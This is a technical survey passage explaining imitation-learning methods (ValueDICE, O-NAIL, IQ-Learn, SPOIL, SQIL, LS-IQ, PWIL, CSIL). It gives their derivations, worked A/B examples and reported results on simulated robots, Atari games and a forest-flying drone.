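$$x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',\,a' \sim \pi}[\nu(s',a')].$$

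Added up along the learner's trajectory, everything cancels except the first step, just as the values did in ML-IRL. What remains is

$$\min_\pi \max_\nu \; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\,a_0 \sim \pi}[\nu(s_0,a_0)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[e^{\nu(s,a) - \gamma \mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]}\Big].$$

This needs only starting states, the expert's recorded transitions, and the actions the learner would choose in those states. The function $\nu$ acts as a Q-function for the cost $-\log u$, so there is no separate reinforcement learning step and no explicit reward.

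ValueDICE still has a saddle point. In the A/B case, when the learner chooses A 50% of the time, the best $\nu$ is −0.47 for A and 0.92 for B. A policy that fully minimises this $\nu$ chooses A every time, so ValueDICE needs small, alternating updates.

ValueDICE also has biased gradients when batches are small, because the logarithm is outside an average. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledged this but found that correcting it made little difference on their tasks. *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) lists this bias and two other faults. ValueDICE mixes in replayed samples when demonstrations are scarce, which changes the objective, and the substitution relies on an assumption that rarely holds in training. According to *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021), the assumption requires samples from a stationary state-action distribution.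 In that paper's half-cheetah tests with demonstrations from different training algorithms, ValueDICE's results varied with the demonstrations, and it sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy.

O-NAIL, the offline version of NAIL, borrows ValueDICE's inner maximisation and replaces the policy update. Arenz and Neumann hold the old policy fixed, solve for $\nu$, and flip its sign to get $Q$, the old policy's expected future total of $\log u$. They then train the new policy towards

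$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp Q(s,a).$$

In the A/B case, this multiplies 0.5 by 1.6 for A and by 0.4 for B, giving 80% and 20% in one update. The policy and $\nu$ no longer optimise one objective in opposite directions, but the same factor is still missing. For the guarantee to hold with large updates, the exponent should be $(1-\gamma)Q$.

They compared the two methods on the hopper, walker, half-cheetah and ant, using up to 50 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each and ten runs per method. Both used the same code and started from a policy trained by behavioural cloning. A search over settings on each side led to very different schedules for the half-cheetah:

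| | ValueDICE | O-NAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Policy steps per round | 1 | 10,000 |
| Q-function steps per round | 5 | 1,000 |
| Policy learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

O-NAIL had clearly higher returns than ValueDICE and also beat behavioural cloning. Arenz and Neumann published the returns as learning curves without final scores, and they caution that they didn't set out to show a practical advantage. Neither O-NAIL nor ValueDICE used regularisation, which often helps adversarial training, although they tried the gradient penalty from the original ValueDICE and found no benefit.

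The schedules show that O-NAIL can work with thousands of steps between switches. They are weaker evidence for the convergence theorem, because ten thousand small steps on an approximate Q-function aren't the exact improvement that the theorem assumes. When training started from a random policy instead of a behaviourally cloned one, ValueDICE did about as well as before, but O-NAIL with the same settings learned nothing. If the expert and learner hardly overlap, a thoroughly trained density-ratio estimate becomes a sharp boundary with no useful slope on either side to guide the policy. Behavioural cloning avoided this problem by giving the learner a starting policy that overlapped with the expert's.

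## IQ-Learn and LS-IQ: one value function in place of reward and policy

ValueDICE and O-NAIL train a policy alongside a function that acts as its Q-function. When there are few enough actions to list, IQ-Learn (inverse soft Q-learning) needs to train only the Q-function, because simple formulas give the policy and the reward from it. LS-IQ (least-squares inverse Q-learning) recasts the version of IQ-Learn used for simulated robots as a regression problem and changes how the ends of episodes are handled.

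### Swapping the reward for a Q-function

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the maximum-entropy objective with its sign flipped and a penalty $\psi$ on the reward:

$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r] - H(\pi) - \psi(r).$$

The expectations, including the one in $H$, are now averages over occupancy measures instead of discounted totals. The unknowns are a reward and a policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning computes a Q-function from a reward, and Garg and colleagues run that calculation backwards, using what they call the inverse soft Bellman operator:

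$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)].$$

For a fixed policy, Q-functions and rewards correspond one-to-one, so a search over Q-functions covers every possible reward. With finitely many states and actions, a Q-function and its reward are related by one linear equation for each state-action pair, and a discount below 1 guarantees that these equations have exactly one solution for the Q-function given the reward.

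Along the learner's trajectory the values cancel as they did in ML-IRL, so its average reward plus entropy equals $(1-\gamma)$ times the value of the first state. If the penalty is an average over the expert's data, and $\phi(r)$ is the reward minus its penalty, the objective becomes

$$\mathcal{J}(\pi, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]\big)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s_0)].$$

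The inner problem asks for the policy that makes this smallest. Since $V^\pi$ has a minus sign in both places, the answer is the policy with the highest $V^\pi$ in every state, provided that $\phi$ increases with the reward. That is the soft-optimal policy, which chooses actions in proportion to $\exp Q$ and has the value $V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$. Substituting it leaves a problem with one unknown:

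$$\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)].$$

The first term raises the reward for what the expert did. The second holds down the value of the starting state, which is the most that any policy could collect. After training, the policy is $\exp(Q - V)$ and the reward for a transition is

$$r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s').$$

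In the earlier two-step example, pressing the left button leads to A and has a Q-value of 1.39. If the value of A is also 1.39, the formula gives the button press a reward of 0, so the reward must come from leaving A. If the value of A is 0, the reward for the press is 1.39. The policy is the same in both cases, and a later section covers which reward the method recovers.

### How the penalty sets the distance

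Maximising over rewards measures the distance between the expert and the learner, and the restriction on the reward determines which distance it is. Garg and colleagues list three cases. The last column gives the distance when the A/B learner is at 50%, with each constant set as shown.

| Restriction on the reward | Distance minimised | A/B value |
|---|---|---|
| Size at most $R_{\max}$ | $2R_{\max}$ times total variation | 0.60 ($R_{\max} = 1$) |
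| Slope at most $K$ | $K$ times Wasserstein-1 | 0.30 ($K = 1$, A and B one unit apart) |
| Penalty $\alpha r^2$ | $\frac{1}{4\alpha}$ times chi-squared | 0.28 ($\alpha = \tfrac12$) |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Wasserstein-1 is the least average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The chi-squared divergence here divides by the expert's probabilities, whereas the version in the earlier table of divergences divides by the learner's. (When Garg and colleagues describe their implementation, they write the penalty as $r^2/(4\alpha)$ instead. The two definitions agree at $\alpha = 1/2$.)

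Other f-divergences fit the same scheme with $\phi(x) = -f^*(-x)$, where $f$ takes the learner's probability divided by the expert's. Garg and colleagues compared several on a lunar-landing game with one demonstration and ten runs each. Jensen-Shannon, Hellinger and chi-squared did about equally well, and the standard form of the reverse KL did worse. A rewritten reverse KL matched the form that ValueDICE uses but avoided its biased gradients. The team chose chi-squared for the harder tasks because Wasserstein-1 was difficult to stabilise there.

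### Where the guarantee weakens

Garg and colleagues prove that the reduced objective is concave in $Q$, so every local maximum is global. The proof requires that $\phi$ never decreases, but with the chi-squared penalty at $\alpha = 1/2$, $\phi$ starts to fall once the reward exceeds 1. The reward at the maximum is below 1, but the objective can stop being concave where the reward is higher, as they acknowledge in an appendix. This does little harm in a finite problem, because the objective is concave everywhere as a function of the reward, and the smooth one-to-one correspondence between rewards and Q-functions ensures that every local maximum in $Q$ is still global. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, because an objective that is concave in the Q-values needn't be concave in the network's weights.

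With continuous actions, IQ-Learn needs a second model, because the value $V$ is then an integral over all possible actions, which usually takes too much computation to evaluate. It therefore trains a separate policy network to approximate $\exp Q$. The Q-function's updates raise $\mathcal{J}(\pi, Q)$ and the policy's updates lower it, so this is min-max training. However, IQ-Learn's soft actor-critic update always moves the policy towards a known target, $\exp Q$, whereas ValueDICE follows the gradient of the shared objective, which can point away from that target when the rewards are above the limit.

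Random transitions cause a further error. The chi-squared penalty squares the reward after averaging over next states, but the data usually contain only one next state for each action. Kang shows that squaring an estimate based on a single next state adds $\gamma^2$ times the variance of that state's value. In IQ-Learn, this extra term unintentionally penalises uncertain outcomes. It is zero in deterministic environments, which include most of the simulated robots.

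Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, argue against eliminating the policy in the first place. If one removes the entropy bonus and the penalty, IQ-Learn's objective before the elimination is the same as theirs:

$$\min_\pi \max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}[Q(s,a')]\big].$$

The paper that introduces SPOIL argues that the reduced objective can be highly nonsmooth, which makes IQ-Learn depend on its regularisation. Without entropy regularisation, for example, $V$ is the largest Q-value, with a kink wherever the best action changes. SPOIL keeps the saddle point and alternates between updating the Q-function and the policy. It finds the Q-function that scores the expert's actions highest relative to the policy's, then multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(\eta Q)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

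SPOIL learns from recordings alone and has a guarantee for any expert, including one whose behaviour no simple policy class could describe. If every policy's Q-function is a weighted sum of known features, the number of expert samples needed for a return gap of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. With neural networks, SPOIL outperformed behavioural cloning and was competitive with the best existing methods. The min-max formulation has the stronger theory here, which suggests that removing min-max optimisation is not always an improvement.

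### Without the penalty, only cloning remains

The average of $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$ is $(1-\gamma)\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$ under any policy's occupancy measure, including the expert's. If there is no penalty, $\phi(r) = r$ and the IQ-Learn objective simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[Q(s,a) - V(s)] = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log \pi_Q(a \mid s)].$$

Kang points out that this is the log-likelihood of the expert's actions. Maximising it is behavioural cloning with the policy written as $\exp(Q - V)$. The next states have dropped out, so the objective no longer depends on the environment.

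ML-IRL maximises the same likelihood, but its planning step keeps the Q-values consistent from one state to the next. IQ-Learn's network outputs Q-values directly, so only the penalty keeps them consistent.

The A/B case has no next state, so the reward equals the Q-value. As before, any two rewards that differ by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ fit the expert exactly.

The chi-squared penalty with $\alpha = 1/2$ chooses among these pairs, but it also changes the policy. Completing the square turns the full objective, up to a constant, into

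$$\min_Q \; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[(r_Q(s,a) - 1)^2\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)],$$

where $r_Q$ is the reward computed from $Q$. Every expert step is pulled towards a reward of 1 while the starting value is pushed down. In the A/B case the two forces balance at 0.15 for A and −0.60 for B. The gap is only 0.75, so the learner chooses A about 68% of the time instead of 80%.

The shift comes from the entropy bonus. The learner minimises half the chi-squared divergence minus the entropy, and near a perfect match, moving slightly towards 50% raises the entropy while barely increasing the divergence. A fresh learner trained on this reward with the same bonus would also reach 68%, so the reward is stable but reproduces a policy that isn't quite the expert's. Garg and colleagues mostly used an entropy weight of 0.01 or less, and at 0.01 the learner would choose A 79.8% of the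 time.

### Learning from recordings alone

In the offline setting, the learner has only the expert's recordings. Garg and colleagues found that directly estimating the starting value led to overfitting, so they replaced it with the average of $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$ over the recorded transitions. With the chi-squared penalty, offline IQ-Learn then minimises the cloning loss plus a penalty on the squared rewards.

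The penalty matters because it ties each state's Q-values to the value of the next state. To test this, Garg and colleagues set the discount to zero on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, using one demonstration. Training became unstable and returns decayed, whereas training with a discount of 0.99 converged. With one demonstration, offline IQ-Learn reached expert performance on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum task, and came close on CartPole. It clearly beat behavioural cloning and ValueDICE on the three offline tasks.

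But the penalty can't help the learner recover from a state that the expert never reaches, because that state's Q-values don't appear in the objective. Collecting new experience doesn't fix this if the penalty covers only expert data, because the learner's samples then only help estimate the starting value. In practice, Garg and colleagues also applied the penalty to the learner's transitions. This pushes their rewards towards zero, so $Q(s,a)$ moves towards $\gamma V(s')$ and actions that lead back to the expert's path get high values.

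Garg and colleagues compared offline and online training in a modified lunar-landing game. The expert always started near the top centre of the screen, but the learner started near the top left. Trained offline, the learner typically flew off the screen. With access to the game and ten demonstrations, it learned to move to the centre and then land, and achieved an average score of 250.

They found a similar contrast on a task in which a simulated arm must reach a target that moves between episodes. With 20 demonstrations, offline IQ-Learn scored 325 and the online version 735, compared with about 990 for the expert. With 50 demonstrations, online IQ-Learn scored 926, GAIL 440 and behavioural cloning 325.

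### The results in 2021

The main robot experiments used a single demonstration and allowed interaction with the simulator.

| Task | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

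IQ-Learn reached more than 92% of the expert's return on every task. The humanoid result stands out most, but GAIL's 233 is a weak baseline, far below the 3,016 that Zeng and colleagues obtained. The reruns described earlier also give some reason for caution about IQ-Learn's scores. With ten demonstrations, ValueDICE rose to 2,001 on the humanoid and 4,507 on the ant, the latter close to IQ-Learn's 4,683.

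Garg and colleagues also tested IQ-Learn on Atari games, with only the screen as input and 20 demonstrations per game. These games have few possible actions, so IQ-Learn can compute the policy exactly from $Q$ and doesn't need a second network.

| Game | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 21 |
| Breakout | 320 | 376 |
| Space Invaders | 807 | 823 |
| BeamRider | 3,025 | 4,295 |
| Seaquest | 2,349 | 2,393 |
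| Qbert | 12,940 | 11,496 |

On the first three games, IQ-Learn scored three to seven times as high as earlier methods such as SQIL, on a scale from random play to the expert. It converged in about 300,000 steps, while GAIL and ValueDICE were still near random play after a million. These results test the original idea most directly, because with discrete actions the method still uses a single model.

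### What a correlation of 0.99 means

Garg and colleagues compared IQ-Learn's rewards with the true ones. On the hopper with ten demonstrations, the correlation was 0.99 for IQ-Learn, 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. On other tasks, IQ-Learn's correlation ranged from 0.99 on CartPole to 0.67 on Pong, with 0.86 on the half-cheetah.

The hopper figure compares total rewards over whole episodes. It shows that the learned reward can separate good episodes from bad ones, which would be useful for ranking behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about the reward at individual steps. Potential shaping can move reward from one step to another, and most of the change cancels over an episode, so a heavily shaped reward could have almost the same totals. Hopper episodes also end when the robot falls, so the total of any reward that is positive at most steps will grow with the time the robot stays up and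 therefore correlate with the true return.

Garg and colleagues compared IQ-Learn with classical maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a small grid, where IQ-Learn recovered very similar rewards more than three times as fast. Unlike Ni and colleagues with f-IRL, they didn't train a new policy on the recovered reward. They acknowledge that the rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which limits their use in other environments, and suggest fitting a separate reward model to the trained Q-function.

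### SQIL: rewards of 1 and 0

Two years before IQ-Learn, *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) proposed a much simpler method, soft Q imitation learning, that doesn't learn a reward. It gives every transition in the demonstrations a reward of 1 and every transition the learner collects a reward of 0, then runs standard soft Q-learning on batches drawn half from each source. Because the demonstrations are in the training data, the learner gets positive rewards before it has reached any of the expert's states itself.

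In the A/B case, A appears in both the expert's and the learner's data. When the expert chooses A 80% of the time and the learner 50%, the average label is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62, for A and 0.29 for B. GAIL's ideal discriminator would output the same values. SQIL has no discriminator, but fitting one Q-value to conflicting labels of 1 and 0 has the same effect.

This also means the reward fades as the learner improves. Once the learner matches the expert, both averages are 0.5. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge the decay but say it doesn't hurt performance if training stops when the Q-function's error settles. Garg and colleagues object that the labels depend on which source each sample came from, so training has no single point to converge to.

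Reddy and colleagues justify SQIL as a form of regularised cloning. Expanding the squared errors shows that SQIL's loss has the same gradient as the cloning loss plus a penalty on squared rewards, except that it lacks a term in the value of the starting state. With that term, it would be offline IQ-Learn's loss with the penalty extended to the learner's data. In tests on four image-based games and three tasks with simpler observations, SQIL beat behavioural cloning and was competitive with GAIL. Garg and colleagues found it uncompetitive on the robot tasks with one demonstration.

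### LS-IQ: a penalty on both sets of data

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, noticed that IQ-Learn's theory and practice used different penalties. The derivation covers only expert data, but the version for simulated robots also penalises rewards in the learner's data, which makes it work much better. They worked out what that version minimises. With equal weights on the two sources and a penalty coefficient $c$, the best reward is

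$$r^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{c} \cdot \frac{\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

This reward lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. Suppose the expert always chooses action A, while the learner still chooses A and B equally often. A penalty computed only on expert data doesn't apply to B, so B's reward can fall without limit. With the mixed penalty and $c = 1/2$, B's reward falls no lower than −2.

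The corresponding distance is the chi-squared divergence between the expert and an equal mixture of expert and learner. It is also bounded, with an upper bound of 1. Al-Hafez and colleagues give 1/2 in their main text, but the bound in their appendix works out to 1.

Completing the square gives the method its name. Apart from an entropy term that doesn't affect the Q-function's update, the objective is

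$$\min_Q \; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[(r_Q - \tfrac1c)^2\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\big[(r_Q + \tfrac1c)^2\big].$$

This is SQIL with labels of $1/c$ and $-1/c$ in place of 1 and 0. In an endless task, adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best, so the two sets of labels differ only in scale. In a task that can end early, the constant matters because it affects whether the learner gains by prolonging the episode.

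The mixed penalty also undermines IQ-Learn's main step, because the penalty depends on the learner's policy and so the policy that minimises the objective is no longer simply proportional to $\exp Q$. Al-Hafez and colleagues correct for this with a second network that predicts future squared rewards. The correction had little effect in their experiments, possibly because it never reverses the order of two rewards. With $c = 1/2$, the corrected reward is $r + r^2/4$, which still increases with $r$ throughout the allowed range from −2 to 2.

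### Ending an episode

IQ-Learn sets the value after an episode ends to zero, so a learner whose steps mostly earn negative rewards can do better by ending the episode early, for example by falling over. LS-IQ instead treats the end state as if the agent stays there forever, receiving the same reward at every step. With $c = 1/2$ and a discount of 0.99, the end state's value is $-2/(1-0.99) = -200$ for the learner and 200 for the expert.

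Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the change on a small navigation task in which the episode ends if the agent enters a forbidden area. IQ-Learn's rule didn't penalise this enough, and the agent often failed to reach the goal. With the new rule, the agent solved the task. On the humanoid, they removed LS-IQ's safeguards one at a time. Without the new rule, some runs never learned to walk. When they also stopped clipping the Q-function's targets to the range from −200 to 200, the Q-values exploded and results varied widely between runs.

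The change that helped LS-IQ most was setting the target for an expert action to 200, as if the expert will earn the maximum reward forever, instead of computing it from the next state's value. This change also has the weakest justification. Al-Hafez and colleagues say that it biases the method and that their justification is only intuitive.

The bias can be large. Suppose the learner already copies the expert and keeps returning to the same state. The least-squares objective gives a reward of 0, halfway between the two labels, but with the fixed target and no entropy bonus, the Q-value settles at about 196 and the implied reward is 1.96. The bias may be harmless for control, since leaving the expert's path still lowers the reward. But the method no longer minimises the divergence that motivated it, and its final reward shouldn't be read as an estimate of the reward that divergence would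 recover.

### LS-IQ's experiments

Al-Hafez and colleagues tested LS-IQ on the five standard robot tasks and a new one with a simulated Atlas humanoid robot. They reimplemented GAIL, its variant VAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn in the same software. In the main comparison, with 1, 5, 10 or 25 demonstrations and five runs per setting, LS-IQ did as well as or better than the other methods. They tuned LS-IQ's penalty and entropy weights for each task but used published settings for the other methods where these existed, which may explain part of its lead.

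As the theory predicts, IQ-Learn's weak results were mostly on tasks where a fall ends the episode. The version that estimates the learner's return directly did badly on Atlas, the walker and the hopper. Another version, which treats every state the learner visits as a starting state, was less affected. Al-Hafez and colleagues suspect that this version penalises the learner's states more heavily, which partly compensates for the missing penalty on falling.

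LS-IQ had its clearest advantage when the demonstrations contained no actions. IQ-Learn fills in the missing actions with ones its current policy would choose. Garg and colleagues reported hopper scores of 2,507 with one such demonstration and 3,465 with ten, but the approach performed poorly in Al-Hafez and colleagues' tests. LS-IQ instead uses a model to infer which action leads from one state to the next. The model can be trained on the learner's own experience because the physics is the same for the learner and the expert. The resulting scores were close to those with the expert's actions.

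### Later uses

Researchers have since applied inverse Q-learning beyond simulated robots. *DO-IQS* (2025) adapts it to optimal stopping, which means deciding when to end a process. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) uses IQ-Learn as its representative method for learning from expert trajectories. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies the objective to language models, which are covered in a later section.

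The most demanding physical test is a drone that flies through forests using a depth camera. *RAPID* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) starts from LS-IQ. Its policy takes a 64-by-64 depth image, the drone's velocity and orientation, and the direction of the goal, and outputs ten waypoints a tenth of a second apart. The expert, a planning program with access to a full map, supplied about 100,000 short trajectories, all in simulation.

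Both reaching the goal and crashing end a flight. With LS-IQ's maximum reward of 2, the drone could receive high rewards at the end even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle, so Kim and colleagues changed the maximum to 0 and kept the minimum at −2. They also computed the value of an ended flight by formula, as Al-Hafez and colleagues had proposed, whereas their LS-IQ baseline estimated it from the Q-function.

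In the densest simulated forest, with the goal 60 metres away, the new version travelled an average of 40 metres over 30 trials, compared with 19 for the LS-IQ baseline and 22 for behavioural cloning. This confirms that the treatment of episode endings matters, but the comparison changes both the formula and the reward, so it is unclear which helped. It also understates the published LS-IQ, which already used the formula.

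Without further training, the real drone flew through forests at up to 8.8 metres per second. In urban tests it flew around a large block and a set of six columns at up to 6.5 metres per second. It sometimes slowed down before an obstacle, although the planner's trajectories kept a constant 7 metres per second. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy captured the expert's intention to avoid collisions. A simpler explanation for at least some of the caution is that the designers assigned a low value to ended flights, since the learner crashes during training and the expert never does. The policy has no memory of earlier images, and a large obstacle such as a wall can trap it after a wrong first turn.

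## PWIL and CSIL: fixing the reward before the policy is trained

The methods covered so far keep revising the reward while the policy trains. SQIL is only a partial exception, because its effective reward still fades as the learner improves. PWIL (primal Wasserstein imitation learning) and CSIL (coherent soft imitation learning) instead use only the demonstrations to derive a rule for computing rewards, then run ordinary reinforcement learning with those rewards.

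### The cheapest way to move a distribution

PWIL minimises the Wasserstein distance between the learner's and the expert's state-action distributions, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Unlike an f-divergence, this measure needs a distance between state-action pairs, but it still gives the learner a direction for improvement when the two distributions don't overlap at all.

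IQ-Learn can also minimise this distance, but it does so through the dual form, a maximum over rewards of limited slope, and this gives a min-max problem. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, use the primal form, a minimum over transport plans:

$$W = \min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sum_{j=1}^{D} d(x_i, y_j)\, \theta_{ij}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the learner's $i$-th state-action pair, with mass $1/T$, and $y_j$ is one of the expert's $D$ pairs, which can each receive mass $1/D$. The plan $\theta_{ij}$ gives the mass moved from $x_i$ to $y_j$. The plan and the policy both minimise $W$, so there is no saddle point.

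The best transport plan depends on the whole episode, but reinforcement learning works better with a reward at every step. PWIL therefore matches greedily, sending each new state-action pair's mass to the nearest expert pairs that still have unmatched mass, and never revises the match. Suppose states are points on a line, the expert visited 0, 4 and 7, and the learner visits 1, then 5, then 2.

| Learner's step | Greedy match | Distance | Best match | Distance |
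|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 7 | | 5 |

At the second step, 4 is the nearest free point, so the greedy plan uses it up and leaves only 7 for the last step. Each step has a mass of one third, so the greedy cost is 2.33, while the true Wasserstein distance is 1.67. The greedy cost is never below the true distance, because the greedy plan is valid (it moves all the mass and overfills no expert pair) and the true distance is the minimum cost over all valid plans.

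### From cost to reward

If $c_i$ is the greedy cost of step $i$ and $n$ is the number of state and action dimensions, the reward is

$$r_i = \alpha \exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta\, T}{\sqrt{n}}\, c_i\right).$$

With $\alpha = \beta = n = 1$, the three steps in the example earn 0.37, 0.37 and 0.007. If the learner visits the same points in the order 1, 2, 5, the rewards are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.14, and the greedy plan is also the best one. Visiting 2 therefore earns 0.14 in one episode and 0.007 in the other. PWIL's rule is fixed, but its output depends on the earlier steps in the episode, so the reward isn't stationary.

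The reward depends on history so that a learner can't keep earning high rewards by staying in one place. A learner that stays at 0 earns 1 on the first step, 0.02 on the second and 0.001 on the third, because it has used up the expert's mass there. When Dadashi and colleagues let expert pairs absorb unlimited mass, performance dropped sharply on the ant, the walker and the half-cheetah.

Because of the exponential, a policy that maximises PWIL's reward need not minimise the upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, although the bound itself is correct. The order 1, 5, 2 has the higher total cost, 7 against 5, but also the higher total reward, 0.74 against 0.64, because the exponential penalises one very bad match less than two mediocre ones. With $\beta$ below about 0.6, the two rankings agree in this example.

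### PWIL on simulated robots

The main tests covered six MuJoCo tasks with 1, 4 or 11 demonstrations and ten seeds. To make the data scarce, Dadashi and colleagues kept only one in 20 transitions, except on the short reaching task. They used the Euclidean distance between state-action vectors, after dividing each dimension by its standard deviation in the demonstrations, and set $\alpha = \beta = 5$ throughout. They trained the policy for a million steps, or 2.5 million on the humanoid, from a replay buffer that already contained 50,000 copies of expert transitions with the maximum reward.

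The main baseline was DAC, a more data-efficient version of GAIL. PWIL's final scores were higher than DAC's on the hopper, ant, half-cheetah and humanoid, about the same on the walker, and lower on the reaching task. DAC needed fewer steps to learn the half-cheetah, ant and reaching task. PWIL ended closer to the expert in true Wasserstein distance on four of the six tasks. The greedy bound stayed close to the true distance, so the exponential seems to have done little harm.

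On the humanoid, PWIL averaged more than 7,000 with a single demonstration. Dadashi and colleagues point out that a score of 5,000 corresponds to standing, so the experts in the earlier tables, who scored about 5,300 to 5,500, probably earned most of their return by staying upright. DAC did badly on the humanoid, where only seven of the 729 settings tried averaged above 1,000.

PWIL has no discriminator to tune and its reward has just two settings, but its performance depends heavily on the distance the designer supplies. Without the division by standard deviations, performance fell significantly on every task except the hopper. For a door-opening task with only camera images, a hand-written distance would have been useless, so the team first trained a network to align frames from 25 human demonstrations and measured distance in the network's internal representation. With this distance, the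 learner opened the door consistently.

### Reading a reward from a cloned policy

CSIL needs no distance. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, start with behavioural cloning and work out which reward would make the clone optimal. They replace the entropy bonus with a penalty, of weight $\alpha$, for departing from a reference policy $p$. When $p$ is uniform, this is the entropy bonus plus a constant. The soft-optimal policy is then

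$$\pi(a \mid s) = p(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\alpha}\right).$$

As in the derivation of ML-IRL, taking logarithms and writing out $Q$ gives

$$\alpha \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s).$$

The right-hand side is the true reward with potential shaping. If the expert is soft-optimal and the clone $q$ is accurate, the log-ratio $\tilde r = \alpha \log (q/p)$ is therefore a shaped version of the expert's reward. CSIL starts from this log-ratio, which can be computed without knowing $Q$, $V$ or the environment. With a uniform $p$ and $\alpha = 1$, $\tilde r$ equals $\log \pi_E$ plus a constant, which is also the reward that AIRL and NAIL reach once the learner matches the expert.

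In the A/B case, the clone chooses A 80% of the time and the reference chooses it 50% of the time, so the rewards are $\ln 1.6 = 0.47$ for A and $\ln 0.4 = -0.92$ for B. These differ by 1.39, as before.

The clone is optimal for this reward in any environment. Subtract the penalty for departing from $p$, and what a policy $\pi$ collects at each step is, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\alpha \log \frac{q}{p} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi}{p}\right] = -\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q).$$

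This is zero for the clone and negative for every policy that acts differently. Watson and colleagues call such a reward coherent with the clone. It addresses the common problem of a cloned policy quickly getting worse when training continues with a newly initialised reward or Q-function. They saw this happen when they started IQ-Learn from a cloned policy.

### What further training adds

If the clone is already optimal, reinforcement learning has nothing to improve. CSIL therefore lowers the weight of the penalty from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, which changes the average amount collected to

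$$-\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) + (\alpha - \beta)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p).$$

(Watson and colleagues print the second weight as $1 - \beta/\alpha$, which is right only for $\alpha = 1$.) The first term keeps the learner close to the clone. The second rewards it for being in states where its own behaviour is far from uniform. If the clone's behaviour is far from uniform only in states the expert visited, this gives the learner an incentive to return to them after a mistake, which cloning alone does not.

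The change also makes the policy more deterministic. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the A/B learner chooses A 94% of the time instead of 80%. This hardly matters for a robot learning from an expert who nearly always does the same thing, but it would distort a model of how people or animals vary their choices.

In practice, policies trained with a uniform reference diverged, so Watson and colleagues penalised departures from the cloned policy instead. The optimality result doesn't cover this change. Even with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the best A/B learner under this version chooses A 94% of the time.

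### States far from the data

CSIL's reward should be positive for the expert's actions, negative for other actions in states the expert visited, and zero everywhere else. For the reward to be zero in unfamiliar states, the cloned policy must match the uniform reference policy there. Ordinary networks instead extrapolate arbitrarily, often choosing the most extreme action with high confidence, which produces large rewards and penalties that have no basis in the demonstrations.

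Watson and colleagues built a network whose wide last layer uses periodic functions. The network approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions return to a chosen default far from the data. When they used ordinary networks instead, the rewards varied so much that training failed and they couldn't finish the comparison.

The approximation isn't perfect, so the practical algorithm keeps adjusting the reward during training. It raises the average reward on the demonstrations and minimises the average of $\tilde r - 1 + e^{-\tilde r}$ on a mixture of stored data. This expression is smallest at $\tilde r = 0$, so minimising it pulls both positive and negative rewards towards zero. Watson and colleagues describe the adjustment as min-max. CSIL's reward is therefore fixed in the basic algorithm but not in the version used for the main robot results. Removing the adjustment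 hurt performance most when there were few demonstrations.

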